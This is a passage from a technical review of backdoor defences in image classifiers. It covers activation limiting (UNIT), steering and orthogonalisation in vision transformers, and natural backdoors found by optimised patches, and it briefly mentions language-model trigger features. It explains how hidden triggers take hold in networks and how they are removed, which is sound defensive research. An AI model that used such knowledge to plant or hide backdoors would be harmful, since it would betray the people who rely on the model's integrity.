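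Pruning results also vary between studies. Adversarial neuron pruning left attacks with an average success rate of about 1% in the tests by Wu and Wang, but 18% in those by Zheng and colleagues and 27% in *UNIT*. The attacks and settings differed, so a backdoor that survives one run of a pruning method may still depend on a few units.

### Limiting activations instead of deleting units

Deleting a unit lowers accuracy on clean images if the network also uses it to classify them. *UNIT* instead puts an upper limit on each unit's activation. If a unit reaches 3 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, a limit of 3 removes most of its response to the trigger without changing its response to clean images.

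The method sets a separate limit for every unit, using 5% of the clean training data:

1. Start each limit at the unit's average activation plus four standard deviations.
2. Lower the limits by gradient descent on the classification loss plus α times the sum of the limits.
3. After each step, check accuracy on held-out clean images. Double α if accuracy has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points, and halve it otherwise.
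4. Repeat for about 50 steps and keep the tightest limits that meet the accuracy requirement.

Over 14 attacks on a ResNet-18, the average success rate fell from 98.39% to 3.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%.

The results for DFST, an attack that uses a sunrise-like colour style as its trigger, show why the separate limits matter. With a limit of 3.5 standard deviations above the average for every unit, the network still assigned 20% of triggered images to the target class. A limit of 1.5 standard deviations reduced this to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. The separate limits also reached 4%, with clean accuracy at 91.6%. Some units therefore need a wide range for clean images, while others need only a much narrower one.

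These results are evidence that much of the trigger's effect depends on unusually high activations. But the method limits activations in all layers at once, and the main paper gives no breakdown by layer. The researchers chose the twelfth layer only as an example when they compared clean and poisoned activations.

None of the three methods was designed to locate a backdoor by depth. A direct test would be to apply one of them to a single ResNet layer at a time, with the same allowed loss of clean accuracy for each layer, and compare the remaining attack success rates.

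### Steering vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues intervened one layer at a time, but in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. Vision transformers represent each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. An additional classification token gathers information from the patches, and the final classifier uses only this token. Most of the tested networks had 12 layers and came from a public collection of backdoored models.

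The researchers computed r, the average change defined earlier, both for the classification token alone and for all tokens together. In 33 networks where the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time, they picked one layer per network and steered there:

| Tokens steered | Clean images sent to the target class by adding r | Triggered images returned to their true class by subtracting r |
|---|---|---|
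| Classification token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| All tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |

Another intervention changes the weights permanently. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to a running total for each token. If r̂ is the direction r scaled to length 1, replacing each output matrix W with

W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

prevents that part from adding anything along r̂. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a part would have added (5, 0), its component along r̂ is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to r̂.

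This procedure, called orthogonalisation, reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It failed only against a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, and the success rate of every other attack fell below 5%. The repaired networks classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to distortion from the triggers.

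Orthogonalisation provides strong evidence that the backdoor depends on this direction. But it changes every layer, so only steering can show how the effect develops with depth.

### How the effect develops across the layers

For static triggers, such as a fixed patch or overlay, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers. This is less informative than it sounds, because a transformer's first step is linear. For an overlay T(x) = 0.9x + 0.1t, adding the steering vector r after that step is equivalent to adding 0.1(t − x̄) to the pixels, where x̄ is the average image, which is nearly the same as adding the trigger itself. Triggers that differ from image to image have no fixed pattern to add, and steering all tokens in the early layers did not match the attack's normal success rate for them.

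The classification token is more informative because the prediction depends on it directly. Steering it in early layers generally had no effect, but the success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. For SSBA, whose trigger is a faint pattern that differs from image to image, the rise began around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets.

Static triggers reached the classification token later than WaNet, SSBA and BPP, which alters an image's colours slightly. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to detect subtle triggers in each patch separately. Two smaller transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed a similar pattern. A simple trigger can therefore be present from the first layer but take until near the end of the network to affect the part that determines the prediction.

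Karayalçin and colleagues point out that steering in the last layers by subtracting r might only stop the network from predicting the target class. Triggered images would then return to their true class even if r did not represent the trigger.

They also searched, without using r, for tiny pixel changes that would alter the prediction for triggered images. Between 20% and 50% of the images went back to their original class, and in later layers the resulting change in activations pointed largely in the opposite direction to r. This suggests that undoing the backdoor involves reversing r. However, images that did not return to their original class showed much the same pattern, so some of it may reflect only a move away from the target class.

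### What carries over to convolutional networks

We can compute the average direction for any layer of any network. The argument about fixed overlays also applies to convolutional networks, because their first step is linear too. We expect steering with a full set of early feature maps to work in these networks for static triggers.

The timing is less likely to carry over from transformers to convolutional networks. A transformer can move information from any patch to the classification token in a single layer. A convolutional network has no such token and usually combines positions near the end, by pooling or in fully connected layers. Until then, information can spread only as far as the receptive fields allow. The closest equivalent to the classification token might be each feature map's average over the image, which one could steer layer by layer.

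Orthogonalisation would also need changes. The transformer's running total has the same coordinates in every layer, so a single direction can be removed throughout. A ResNet has a similar running total, but the number of feature maps changes several times and a rectifier follows each addition, so a ResNet would need at least one direction for each stretch of layers with the same number of maps. A plain network such as VGG-16 has no running total, so each layer would need its own direction.

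The distinction between detecting a trigger and acting on it probably applies beyond convolutional networks. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that language model features that almost perfectly detected a trigger often had no control over the behaviour it caused.

### Triggers in normally trained networks

A trigger can also change predictions in a network that nobody has poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 such triggers, which they call natural backdoors, in 56 normally trained models. In one VGG-16, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class.

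Tao and colleagues found these triggers by optimisation. For a patch, they adjusted a mask and a pattern to make the network assign the target label to many images, while penalising larger masks. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patches succeeded 88.31% of the time on average. Warps reached only 31.50%, which they attribute to the lack of such line distortions in real images.

Triggers optimised on three networks also worked on others with different architectures, in most cases more than 70% of the time. The networks were trained on the same data, so Tao and colleagues suspect that they all learned similar low-level features that happen to correlate with a class. A patch that strongly activates such features could change the prediction even if no unit is dedicated to the patch.

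Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning did little to remove the natural backdoors, presumably because the units responsible also help to classify clean images. Retraining a network on patches generated during training worked better, reducing the success rate of patches from 94.99% to 26.93%, though it lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. But triggers that combine half of one image with half of another still worked every time.

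Activation clustering also failed to detect images with natural triggers. The method relies on poisoned and clean images receiving the same label for different reasons, but a natural trigger may supply some of the same features as real images of the target class. An optimised patch could still push those features far beyond their usual range, so a detector that looks for extreme activations might catch poisoned images that clustering doesn't separate from clean ones.
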